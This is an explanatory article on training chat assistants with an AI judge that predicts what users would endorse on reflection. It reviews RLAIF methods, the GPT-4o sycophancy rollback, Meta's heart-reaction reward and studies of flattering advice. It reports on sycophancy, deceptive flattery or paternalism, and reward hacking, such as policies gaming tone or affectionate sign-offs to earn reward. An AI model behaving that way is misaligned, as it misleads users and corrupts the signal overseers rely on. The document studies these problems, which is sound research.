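# Using AI predictions of what people would endorse on reflection as a training reward

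## What does it mean to reward a model for what a person would endorse on reflection?

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models, which are programs trained to continue text using an enormous amount of human writing. This training gives a model knowledge and fluency, but no particular tendency to answer questions well. Developers therefore add another stage of training, in which a judge compares the model's answers and the developers adjust the model to produce more answers like the ones the judge preferred. What the model learns from this stage depends heavily on who the judge is and what question the judge is asked.

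Raters are usually asked something like "which of these answers is better?" and reply right after reading. Some proposals instead use a second language model to predict which answer the person would stand behind after thinking it over or learning more, and train the assistant on that prediction. Few published schemes do exactly this, so much of the evidence on whether it works comes from similar methods.

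### How training on feedback works

In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model being trained, called the policy, writes two answers to the same request, and a human rater picks one. Developers collect thousands of these picks and use them to train a separate model, the reward model, to score answers so that the ones raters picked tend to score higher than the ones they passed over. The policy then answers new requests, the reward model scores those answers, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. The policy learns to produce whatever raises the score, including features that raters liked for poor reasons.

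Human picks are slow and expensive to collect, so developers often use an AI judge instead, a language model instructed to compare or score answers. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) tested this replacement at Google in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They gave the judge instructions, sometimes a few worked examples, and then a text with two candidate answers labeled 1 and 2. They used the probabilities the judge assigned to "1" and "2" as its next word, which give a graded preference (60 to 40, say) rather than only a winner. Because the judge tended to favor an answer based on its position, they ran each pair in both orders and averaged the results. The later steps were the same as with human picks.

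Training on AI feedback worked about as well as training on human feedback. On a summarization task, people preferred the policy trained on AI feedback to the starting model 71 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for the policy trained on human feedback, and they showed no preference between the two in a direct comparison. The researchers estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. The models date from 2023, so the exact figures matter less now than the method, which is common.

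In that experiment, Lee and colleagues scored the AI judge on how often it agreed with human raters' picks, and they scored the finished policies by having people rank answers they had just read. Replacing human raters with an AI judge made the feedback cheaper but didn't change its target. It also turned the judge's question into text that a developer can edit. The proposal builds on this, because a developer can add one sentence to the prompt asking the model to predict what a human rater will think of an answer a year from now, instead of waiting a year to find out.

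### One loan, two answers

Suppose a person asks an assistant, "My brother is opening a restaurant and wants to borrow my savings. Should I lend them to him?" Answer A warmly praises the person's loyalty, points out that plenty of good restaurants started with family money, and recommends making the loan. Answer B asks how much of the money the person could afford to lose.

Immediate approval is how the person rates an answer right after reading it, for example with a thumbs-up. Someone who half hoped to hear "yes" will probably give A a thumbs-up. Reflective endorsement is whether the person would still stand behind an answer after thinking, learning the relevant facts or seeing the results. The two can agree, since many people would like B at once, and some would lend the money, lose all of it and still be glad that A had encouraged them.

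The same split applies to AI judges. A plain judge is asked which answer is better or more helpful, with no mention of reflection. An endorsement judge is asked which answer the person would endorse after a stated change in their situation, called the reflection condition. Four common conditions are more time, more facts, knowledge of the outcome, and discussion with other people.

A developer has to specify which one, because they can differ for the same person and the same loan. Here is an invented example.

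| Reflection condition | What changes for the lender | Answer they would then endorse |
|---|---|---|
| None (immediate approval) | Nothing; they have just read both answers | A |
| More time | After a week they remember that these savings are their only cushion if they lose their job | B |
| More facts | They see the brother's accounts: a cheap lease, and firm catering orders for the first year | A |
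| Known outcome | Two years on, roadworks have emptied the street, the restaurant has closed and the money is gone | B |
| Discussion with others | Their partner says the household can live on one salary and would rather help than refuse | A |

The lender makes no reasoning error in any row, but takes different things into account in each. If an endorsement judge's prompt specifies only "on reflection", the judge will still produce a verdict, but nobody will know which row it belongs to. Some rows are also a fairer test of the answer than others, because the lender could have asked for the accounts before lending, but nobody could have looked up the roadworks.

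### Where the idea comes from

The idea long predates chat assistants. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, describes a man named Fred who must choose between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B Fred's volition, and argues that giving Fred box A does not really help him. One reason is that Fred's regret is predictable to anyone who knows where the diamond is.

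The essay then makes a far larger proposal, that a superintelligent AI should act on what humanity as a whole would want under better conditions. The list above recognizably derives from those conditions. "Knew more" corresponds to more facts. "Thought faster" corresponds to more time, since it covers what a person would prefer after an extra week of thinking about a problem. "Had grown up farther together" corresponds to discussion with others, on a very large scale. One condition, that people be more like the people they wish they were, has no counterpart in the table. A later restatement, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, adds perfect self-knowledge and better self-control, which would be hard to account for in a prediction about a restaurant loan.

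Yudkowsky also named two problems with extrapolating a person's wishes. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now, and spread is how unpredictable that wish is. The case of Fred's diamond has almost no distance or spread. The loan case has little distance, since the lender would easily understand any verdict in the table, but it has a good deal of spread. Yudkowsky wanted an AI facing too much spread to stop and call a programmer instead of guessing. An endorsement judge can take the milder step of scoring the two answers at 50–50.

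Paul Christiano, who later helped develop training on human feedback, applied the idea to individual actions instead of the future of humanity. Christiano's 2014 essay *Approval directed agents*, preserved on the website Arbital, describes something very close to an endorsement judge. In it, an agent, Arthur, works for a human, Hugh. Arthur uses a system that can answer questions in ordinary language, and asks it what rating from 0 to 1 Hugh would give each available action after a few hours to consider it. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh never has to do the rating, so the designer can imagine him with as much time as they like, along with hindsight and a staff of assistants. In 2014 the essay had to assume that the question-answering system existed, but that system is now the easiest part to obtain.

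Christiano preferred a few hours of reflection to a few centuries, because very long reflection might change Hugh's priorities in ways the present Hugh would find bizarre, and short reflection is easier to predict. A companion essay, Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, adds that modest reflection may be enough because a person judging an action needs to know only what the AI knows at the time, whereas judging an entire future would require becoming far wiser than anyone alive. In the loan case, the judge has to work out which answer looks better given what anyone could know that day, not whether the restaurant will survive.

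A reward based on hindsight can ignore how bad a mistake would be, as the Arbital essay on Arthur and Hugh shows. Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1 percent chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will. If Hugh gives a 1 to whichever action turns out best and a 0 to everything else, a small delay and a fatal fall both get a 0. Driving across then has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives. The loan has the same problem. Suppose the restaurant has a 70 percent chance of success, and the lender will prefer A if it succeeds and B if it fails. If a judge awards one point to the answer hindsight favors, A's expected score is 0.7 and B's is 0.3, even if failure would ruin the lender and success would bring only modest interest. Christiano suggested either rating the action on what was wise beforehand or making the rating reflect how bad the bad outcome is.

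A third essay, Arbital's *Implementing our considered judgment*, explains what makes the predictions accurate. Christiano defines considered judgment as the answer a person would write down after a few days of work, using ordinary tools and an oracle that instantly returns their own considered judgment on any smaller question. A strong predictor answers for the person 99 percent of the time. The other 1 percent of the time, the person does the work and the predictor learns from the result. Christiano's first version trained the predictor on random questions, most of which are gibberish, so the predictor could be right nearly always and still be wrong on every question anyone cared about. The fix was to draw the training questions from the same pool as the real ones.

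A scheme that has a model predict people's second thoughts but never collects any real ones leaves out that 1 percent. However, the Arbital essay on abstract approval-direction concedes that reflection collected as training data has to be short, on the order of a week, which may not be enough time to inform the person properly.

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, defined human values roughly as whatever makes people choose one option over another, "suitably corrected by reflection". They expected direct questions to draw out mostly fast, intuitive judgment, and they wanted slow deliberation represented too. For example, they suggested asking which option a person prefers in light of a particular argument, instead of asking "do you prefer A or B?" They also warned that what people would conclude without their limitations may not be well defined, since a human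 being is not a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty brain. To address these problems, they proposed experiments on people that involved no machine learning.

Language models then made the older ambition look more practical. *A Proposal for Importing Society's Values* (Leike, 2023) is subtitled "Building towards Coherent Extrapolated Volition with language models". *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training its models, says that acceptable forms of reliance on the assistant are those a person "would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may be happy never to learn to write it, but someone who has said they want to improve their skills may not endorse the same reliance. This principle concerns the assistant's conduct, and it does not establish that Anthropic scores answers with an endorsement judge.

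### The bet, and two reasons to doubt it

The scheme assumes that a model trained on human writing has learned a lot about how people reconsider their decisions. People write at length about loans to relatives, what happened next, and what they wish someone had asked them first. A model trained on these accounts might predict the lender's later view better than the lender can when making the loan. Askell and colleagues make a similar assumption when they tell Claude to draw on humanity's accumulated wisdom about being a good presence in someone's life.

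Irving and Askell proposed a narrower use for such text. Ideally, they wrote, books and the internet would supply information about the world, and fresh human judgments would separate the good patterns from the bad. One could argue that an endorsement judge respects that division, because "people in this position tend to regret it" is a fact about the world. But the reward then treats this fact as a judgment that no living person has confirmed.

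The first doubt is whether the prediction is accurate. The forum post *Alignment* proposes that an AI do what its user would have wanted. One commenter objects that a text predictor can only produce the kind of text that already exists. If asked for blueprints of a working fusion power plant, it would imitate fictional ones, because no real ones exist. Regret is much better documented than fusion, but the record is probably lopsided, since someone whose brother repaid a loan without trouble has little reason to write about it.

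Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, raise a related problem with asking people directly what they would prefer if one of their beliefs proved false. They consider such questions a real but partial improvement over on-the-spot feedback, because a person's existing beliefs can distort the reply and accuracy still depends on what somebody prefers. An endorsement judge adds another step, because a model has to guess that reply. Even a perfect guess could reward deception. Kazeev and Phan describe flattery as deception in pursuit of approval, and paternalism as its mirror image, deception in pursuit of good outcomes. A reward for the lender's later gratitude could favor an answer that exaggerates how often restaurants fail.

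The second doubt is whether the added words about reflection change anything except the style that earns the reward. They might change nothing, because a capable plain judge may already prefer B, since asking what someone can afford to lose is good advice by ordinary standards. Or they might push the judge toward surface features, meaning properties of an answer's wording that can change while the advice stays the same. Suppose answer A began with "This is a big decision, only you can weigh it, and it's worth taking your time," but still praised the lender's loyalty and recommended handing over the savings. If the endorsement judge now prefers this version to B, it has responded to the thoughtful tone, and a policy trained on its scores can earn the reward by adding the same sentence to its answers without changing its advice.

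## How far does immediate approval differ from what people endorse later?

An endorsement judge can improve on a thumbs-up only where people stop endorsing answers they liked at first. This does happen, and at least one company has withdrawn a model after giving immediate approval too much influence over its training. It is harder to establish how often it happens, because researchers have rarely asked the same person about the same answer twice.

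### Two rewards built on users' reactions

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The update had made the model more sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions.

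Training for the update had included a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI combines many reward signals, and their relative weights shape how the model behaves. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but in what it called an early assessment, OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

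Immediate approval also misled OpenAI when it tested the update. Before launch, the company gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their ratings, preferences and usage. Some expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the update based on the users' response. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

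OpenAI's account does not mention later asking users who had liked the update whether they still did. The company judged the model partly against its own published rules for model behavior, which discourage sycophancy. The withdrawal therefore shows that users' immediate approval differed from the developer's standards, but it is unknown how many users would have taken back their thumbs-up.

Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta built a reward from a similar signal in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025). Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a response to attach a heart, which Meta calls a "love" reaction. Only about 0.1 percent of responses get one. The researchers assembled a million examples, selected so that a tenth of them had hearts, and trained a reward model to estimate the probability that a response would receive one. They then trained three versions of a Llama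 model, each with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, and with a weight on hearts of 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the rate of hearts rose by 9.7 percent with the lower weight on hearts and by 28 percent with the higher one. Most visibly, the tone became more positive and bubbly. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell, and helpfulness fell further as the weight grew. When the researchers pushed the training too far, the model repeatedly closed with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often leave a heart to end a conversation warmly, so an affectionate goodbye is an easy way to earn one. The reward model also tended to score appropriate refusals lower, because people seldom send a heart after a refusal.

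Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlated with continued use. Users whose share of hearts on their first day was ten percentage points higher had 8 percent higher odds of still using Meta AI in their second week, compared with 5 percent higher odds for the same difference in thumbs-up. Continued use is weak evidence of reflective endorsement, because people keep using many things they wish they used less.

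### What users approve of in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations in which Anthropic's assistant Claude could lead people away from their own considered position. They call a person disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. They chose these three criteria because each can lead people to do things they later regret, so their subject is close to reflective endorsement. However, they did not ask any users for their considered views.

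The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what someone values, so they mostly measured the potential for distortion. Claude could distort a user's beliefs by confirming a conspiracy theory, their value judgments by declaring that their partner is toxic, or their actions by writing a breakup message for them to send word for word. A small Claude model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the potential for distortion in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95 percent of its ratings fell within one level of a human's rating, which is a lenient test on a four-level scale.

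The researchers applied this method to 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from December 12 to 19, 2025. Severe potential was rare. Its most common kind, distortion of beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 percent of those about software development. Immediate approval is therefore an especially doubtful guide in conversations like the one about lending savings to a brother.

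Sharma and colleagues studied approval in a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They compared the share of thumbs-up ratings in each group with the average for all rated conversations.

| What the conversation contained | Share of thumbs-up ratings |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, value judgments or actions | Above average for all three |
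| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | Above average |
| Signs that the user's value judgments had been distorted | Well below average |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | Well below average |

The low ratings in the last two rows are partly a result of the method, because the classifier identified distorted actions and value judgments partly from expressions of regret. For example, some users sent a partner or relative messages that Claude had drafted, then came back to write "I regretted it instantly" or "it wasn't me". Someone who has just written that is unlikely to give a thumbs-up. The rows still show that ordinary ratings can reflect regret when users see the consequences before they rate.

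The high ratings have other possible explanations too. Each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer. People who ask for a firm verdict may just be pleased to get one. Sharma and colleagues accept that the pattern could reflect "a robust human desire to defer", which some people might well endorse on reflection.

### Why a false belief rarely leads to regret

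People usually start to regret advice when an event reveals a mistake. Someone who sends a badly judged message finds out quickly, because the other person blocks them or replies angrily. But someone who comes to believe that their relatives are spying on them may never see anything that settles the question, and can treat every coincidence as further proof.

Sharma and colleagues describe a group of about 50 such cases. Users told Claude things like "you've opened my eyes", and then appeared to end relationships, send confrontational messages or prepare public announcements. Some lost money or faced legal trouble, but most still expressed belief rather than regret. In the December sample, the researchers found signs of an adopted false belief in 0.048 percent of conversations and signs of distorted action in 0.018 percent. They consider both figures lower bounds, since users can act on bad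 advice without noticing, or notice and not return to tell the chatbot.

The same thing could happen with the loan. Suppose answer A had falsely claimed that nine in ten family-funded restaurants succeed, and the brother's restaurant then failed. The lender could conclude that they had been unlucky and still recommend the assistant to friends. Knowing the outcome and thinking for another year would not change this unless the lender also learned the real failure rate.

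If developers ask an endorsement judge only what the lender will think a year from now, it may correctly predict that the lender will still be happily misinformed, and so reward the false claim. Asking what the lender would think after learning the relevant facts avoids this, provided the judge has those facts.

### Do standard reward models already correct the problem?

Developers rarely train on raw thumbs ratings alone, so Sharma and colleagues also tested a standard reward model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 3,600 conversations, each ending with a request that invited a disempowering answer, such as to confirm a suspicion or make a decision. The researchers kept the 360 conversations most likely to draw such an answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 answers to each, and Opus labeled whether each answer supported disempowerment.

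The researchers next used best-of-N sampling, which scores N answers with a reward model and keeps the highest-scoring one. Raising N selects more strongly for answers the reward model scores highly. The share of disempowering answers among the winners would therefore rise with N if the reward model tended to score them higher than other answers, and fall if it tended to score them lower. The share did not change substantially in either direction, so the reward model did not strongly favor these answers, as users' ratings would suggest, but it did not reliably select against them either. The prompts were artificial and deliberately difficult, so the test cannot show how often this matters in ordinary use.

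Sharma and colleagues also warn that the labels were noisy. Opus sometimes gave different labels to answers with no apparent difference, or to answers with identical advice because one added a phrase such as "but you know best". In one of their published examples, a parent's three-year-old is having a tantrum because the television is off. Both answers tell the parent to hold firm and suggest similar words to use. Opus labeled the more commanding answer disempowering, and the reward model scored it 1.246. The other answer, which included "you know your kid and your situation best", scored 0.559.

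The researchers picked such pairs to illustrate the reward model favoring the answer with the worse label, so the examples can't be used to estimate how often that happens. They also show why a label for disempowerment cannot replace a person's considered view. Both answers gave the parent the same advice, so it is hard to see why the parent would think better of the second one a week later. An endorsement judge that preferred it because of the added phrase would be rewarding a surface feature.

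### Experiments on flattering advice

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people to receive flattering or less flattering advice. They used random assignment because records of past conversations can't show whether flattery itself raises approval, since people who receive flattering answers may have asked different questions. They first compared how 11 leading models and human advisers respond to accounts of what people have done. The models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than the human advisers did.

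They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. In the first two, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dispute from a Reddit forum, as the person whom readers had judged to be in the wrong. Each read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives in an eight-turn chat with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model.

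After the live chat, participants who had talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves 25 percent more in the right than the others did, and they were 10 percent less willing to apologize or repair the relationship in other ways. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, where participants rated themselves 62 and 43 percent more in the right and were 28 and 21 percent less willing to make repairs. Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic answers about 9 percent higher in quality in both experiments covered by the preprint, the live chat and one of the imagined-dispute experiments (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). They also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again.

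One experiment also varied the reply's tone, making it either warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like. Tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make repairs. Whose side the reply took did matter, so making a model sound less friendly would not solve this problem.

Cheng and colleagues collected these judgments in a single sitting, so the experiments do not show what participants would think after calming down. The forum's verdict is at best a rough substitute, since it reflects strangers' opinions rather than the participant's own. But the results suggest that waiting may not be enough to correct these judgments, because the advice changed the beliefs that people would later use to assess it. Someone who leaves a chat convinced that they did nothing wrong has little reason to reconsider the advice.

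*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer study, which assigned 1,364 participants to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging model, or to no AI. Those with a model had 12 conversations over three weeks about choices that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The sycophantic group consistently found the conversations more helpful and felt better after them, and they felt increasingly understood by the model over the three weeks.

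Meanwhile, they were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though the two groups spent similar amounts of time with other people. The steady ratings show that the appeal of flattery does not fade quickly with use, but participants rated a new conversation each time, so nobody was reconsidering advice from an earlier week.

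Two of the team's shorter experiments suggest that a more specific question can help even without reflection. In the first, 391 people rated either the sycophantic or the neutral model. The sycophantic model scored higher on emotional support and on making people feel valued, but not significantly higher on practical advice or new perspectives. In the second, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6 percent chose to continue with the sycophantic model. They tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than people who chose another model to say that theirs gave the most useful advice. A developer could therefore get part of the benefit of an endorsement judge by asking a plain judge about the advice alone. This won't always work, because Cheng and colleagues' participants also rated flattering answers higher on quality.

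### Asking people again weeks later

The UK AI Security Institute's *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) is the follow-up study that comes closest to collecting hindsight ratings of AI advice. The researchers recruited 2,302 people in Britain to talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. About 95 percent came back two to three weeks later, when the researchers asked whether they had followed the advice and whether doing so had made them feel better.

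Of those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6 percent said they had followed the model's advice, compared with 59.5 percent of the hobby group, who also received suggestions. People who followed the advice rated its benefit about one point higher on a five-point scale than people who didn't. This gap was almost the same in both groups, so it may reflect the kind of person who follows advice more than the quality of the advice. Overall, the two groups did not differ in how much they said the advice had helped.

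People who had discussed a problem with the model reported lower well-being right after the conversation than people who had discussed hobbies, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. A reward based on mood at the end of a chat would have trained the model to avoid discussing people's problems, with no lasting benefit to them. Some immediate answers were still informative, since people who said right after the chat that they intended to follow the advice were more likely to report later that they had.

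Heavier use may do harm that doesn't show up in how people rate a single conversation. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked a group of French adults to hold at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. The daily conversations increased loneliness and depressive feelings and lowered life satisfaction. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reported for Fortune that the experiment involved 12,365 people and that those who talked to chatbots enjoyed the conversations. Since the researchers assigned people to the conversations, the harm is unlikely to come from lonely people seeking out chatbots. People can enjoy each conversation, approve of each answer on reflection, and still be worse off for having spent so much time talking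 to a chatbot.

Longer follow-ups also lose people. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with artificial characters, and reached only 439 of them about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted less interaction with other people, which in turn predicted lower well-being. The study corrected statistically for the missing participants. A company collecting hindsight ratings would need a similar correction, because the users who most regret its advice may be the first to leave.

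### Regret, harm, learning and dependence

What these studies measure can differ from reflective endorsement. As in the loan case, someone can be harmed by following advice, or regret the result, and still endorse the advice. Regret about an outcome is evidence against an answer only if the person would now prefer a different answer.

Dependence and lost learning are also hard to judge, because whether someone would endorse relying on a tool depends on whether they wanted the skill themselves, as with the person who asks for code. Sharma and colleagues do not consider it disempowering to lose the ability to navigate by the stars after gaining access to GPS. None of these experiments tested what people learned from the advice. Ibrahim and colleagues came closest by measuring intellectual humility, roughly the willingness to accept that one might be wrong, and found no significant difference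 between the sycophantic and neutral groups.

Measuring the difference directly would mean showing a person two answers, recording which they prefer, and asking again about the same two answers after the person has reflected under specified conditions. The user study for RLHS, a training method based on simulated consequences, comes closer to this because it collected immediate and hindsight ratings from the same people. None of the studies above collected both kinds of rating for real advice about participants' own lives. Until a study does, developers will lack a good estimate of how often people change their minds about such advice, and they will have few real judgments made after reflection to check an endorsement judge's predictions against.

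## How is a predicted endorsement turned into a training reward?

Kazeev and Phan point out that long-term outcomes are hard to turn into a dense training signal, one that covers every answer instead of a few. An endorsement judge avoids this problem by predicting a verdict for every answer. A developer can then feed those predictions into the pipeline that Lee and colleagues used for ordinary AI feedback.

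### Two prompts for one loan

First the policy writes two answers to the same request, with enough randomness in its choice of words that the answers differ. The judge then compares them. The simplest instructions that Lee and colleagues gave their judge essentially asked which answer was better. For the question about lending savings to a brother, a plain prompt might read:

> Below are a person's message to an assistant and two possible answers. Which answer is better? Reply with 1 or 2.

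An endorsement prompt might read:

> Below are a person's message to an assistant and two possible answers. Imagine that the person reads both answers and then thinks about the decision for a week. They learn nothing new about the restaurant and do not find out how it does. Which answer would they then endorse as advice for the day they asked? Reply with 1 or 2.

The second prompt specifies that the person has only more time to reflect, with no new facts or knowledge of the outcome. The judge also makes a prediction about that particular person, whereas under the plain prompt it gives its own opinion.

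In an invented example, the plain judge gives answer A, which recommends the loan, a probability of 0.70 when A comes first and 0.54 when it comes second, for an average of 0.62. The endorsement judge gives A 0.41 and 0.29, for an average of 0.35. Position can sway real judges even more. When Lee and colleagues swapped the order of two summaries, their largest judge chose the same position both times for 18 percent of pairs, and their smallest for 56 percent.

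### From a probability to a reward

The policy needs a score for each answer, not a probability for each pair. The usual link between the two is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) calls simple and widely used. If r(A) and r(B) are the two answers' scores, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and the probability approaches 1 as A's lead grows. Only the difference matters, since adding ten points to both scores changes nothing. Turning the formula around gives the gap in reward that a given probability implies:

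r(A) − r(B) = ln(P / (1 − P))

For the plain judge, 0.62 / 0.38 is about 1.63, and its natural logarithm is 0.49. For the endorsement judge, 0.35 / 0.65 is about 0.54, and its logarithm is −0.62.

| Invented figures for the loan | Plain judge | Endorsement judge |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of preferring A | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| Implied reward gap, A minus B | +0.49 | −0.62 |
| Direction of training | Toward answers like A | Toward answers like B |

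The two judges read the same answers, but training on their verdicts pushes the policy in opposite directions. A change in a verdict can also affect training without reversing its direction. If the probability of A fell from 0.90 to 0.60, training would still favor A, but the gap would shrink from 2.20 to 0.41.

Developers train the reward model to produce scores that fit thousands of verdicts at once, rather than calculating these gaps pair by pair, because the policy will later write answers that no judge has compared. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the most common design takes a language model and adds a small output layer that turns a request and an answer into a single number.

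Training minimizes a loss, a measure of how badly the scores fit the verdicts. Let p be the judge's probability for A, and q the probability that the reward model's current scores imply under the Bradley-Terry formula. Lee and colleagues used the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −[p × ln(q) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − q)]

The loss is lowest when q equals p. If the reward model starts with equal scores for both answers, q is 0.5. Because the endorsement judge's p is 0.35, training lowers A's score relative to B's until the gap reaches −0.62, at which point this pair no longer changes the scores.

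A graded verdict like this is called a soft label. A human pick is usually a hard label, with p equal to 1 or 0, so the loss keeps shrinking no matter how far apart the scores move. Soft labels suit predicted endorsements better because the judge's verdicts are often uncertain, and the reward model's scores should reflect that uncertainty.

The reward model is trained on the answers and which of them won, without the words "thinks about the decision for a week". It learns to reward features that the winning answers have in common. If the winners tend to include a question about what the person could cope with losing, the model may learn to reward that question. If they also tend to sound thoughtful, it may learn to reward the tone, even if the judge ignored it.

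A more accurate reward model does not guarantee a better policy. Lee and colleagues trained one reward model on labels from their simplest prompt and another on labels from a detailed prompt that asked for reasoning. The first model agreed with human choices 77.9 percent of the time and the second 74.2 percent, but people preferred the policy trained with the second. A developer would therefore need to test an endorsement reward by evaluating the finished policy's answers, preferably with people who have had time to reflect.

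### Asking the judge for a score

A reward model can also go out of date, because it learns from answers the policy wrote before training, and the policy then starts writing different kinds of answers. Lee and colleagues avoided this by having the judge score each new answer directly during training. Their prompt for helpful dialogue described a score of 1 as "useless and dishonest" and a score of 10 as perfectly helpful and honest.

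They didn't simply take the judge's favorite number. They read off the probability that it assigned to each score from 1 to 10, scaled these so that they added up to 1, and calculated a weighted average:

score = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10)

Suppose an endorsement judge assigns answer B a probability of 0.3 of scoring 6, 0.6 of scoring 7 and 0.1 of scoring 8. The probability-weighted average is 6.8. Lee and colleagues rescaled their scores to run from −1 to 1. A linear rescaling, (score − 5.5) / 4.5, would give B a reward of 0.29.

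In one comparison, people preferred summaries from a policy trained directly on the judge's scores over summaries from a policy trained through a reward model 60 percent of the time. The same small model was the judge in both cases. However, training directly on the scores requires running the judge on every answer throughout training, which takes a lot of computation if the judge is a large model or writes out its reasoning.

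Direct scores can also follow Christiano's suggestion that a rating reflect how bad the bad outcome is. In the version of the loan example where the restaurant has a 70 percent chance of success and the lender will prefer A if it succeeds, a comparison based on hindsight gives A a probability of 0.7 and a reward gap of +0.85. But if the lender would score A at 8 after a success and 1 after losing everything, and would score B at 7 either way, A's expected score is 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 1 = 5.9, which is lower than B's. This works only if the prompt makes clear that a low score means serious regret, and if the judge assigns probabilities to both outcomes instead of considering only one.

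### Updating the policy

Lee and colleagues used the scores to adjust the policy with a version of REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm from 1992. A second network estimates the expected reward at each point in an answer. The algorithm makes the words in that answer more likely if the actual reward is higher than expected and less likely if it is lower.

If the endorsement judge's gap of −0.62 became scores of −0.31 for A and +0.31 for B, and the expected reward were zero, the policy would become less likely to write A and more likely to write B. One pair about one loan would have a barely noticeable effect, but training on thousands of requests would teach the policy to include questions about affordable losses in cases no judge had scored, such as a friend's startup or a cousin's mortgage.

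A policy that pursues reward without limit tends to find answers that score well and read badly, a problem known as reward hacking. Lee and colleagues therefore trained the policy to maximize

(1 − β) × reward − β × KL

Here KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's word probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as. The researchers set β to 0.05, so the reward still counted for most of the total. The trained policies still often ended summaries with stray periods or spaces, which the researchers removed before people rated them. Summaries from the policy trained on AI feedback also grew from an average of 132 characters to 164. After a statistical correction for length, that policy's win rate against the starting model fell from 71 to 59 percent.

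The same penalty would apply to a policy trained on predicted endorsement, and here too it would not depend on the reason for a change. Opening every answer with "take your time with this" moves a policy only slightly from its starting point, so the penalty would do little to discourage it.

### Which reflection, and whose?

An endorsement prompt also has to specify things that a plain prompt leaves out. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) argue in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* that training for long-term benefit must make explicit whose welfare it serves, over what period and by which values. The prompt has to cover much of this in a few sentences.

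The condition in the sample prompt, a week of thought, is fairly easy to predict, but it leaves any false beliefs in place. A developer could instead ask what the lender would prefer after learning the relevant facts. However, the judge can't see the brother's accounts, so even with "more facts" in the prompt, its verdict depends on its guess about what they show. Suppose the judge assigns a 30 percent chance to the accounts being strong, and predicts that the lender would prefer A with probability 0.8 if they are and 0.2 if they aren't. Averaging over the two cases gives a probability of 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38 that the lender would prefer A.

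Knowledge of the outcome is the condition researchers can most easily check against real people. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) introduces BITE, a browser extension that asks people to rate the output from their own chatbot conversations when they receive it and again after they have acted on it. In a two-week proof-of-concept trial, the same people's first and later ratings often diverged.

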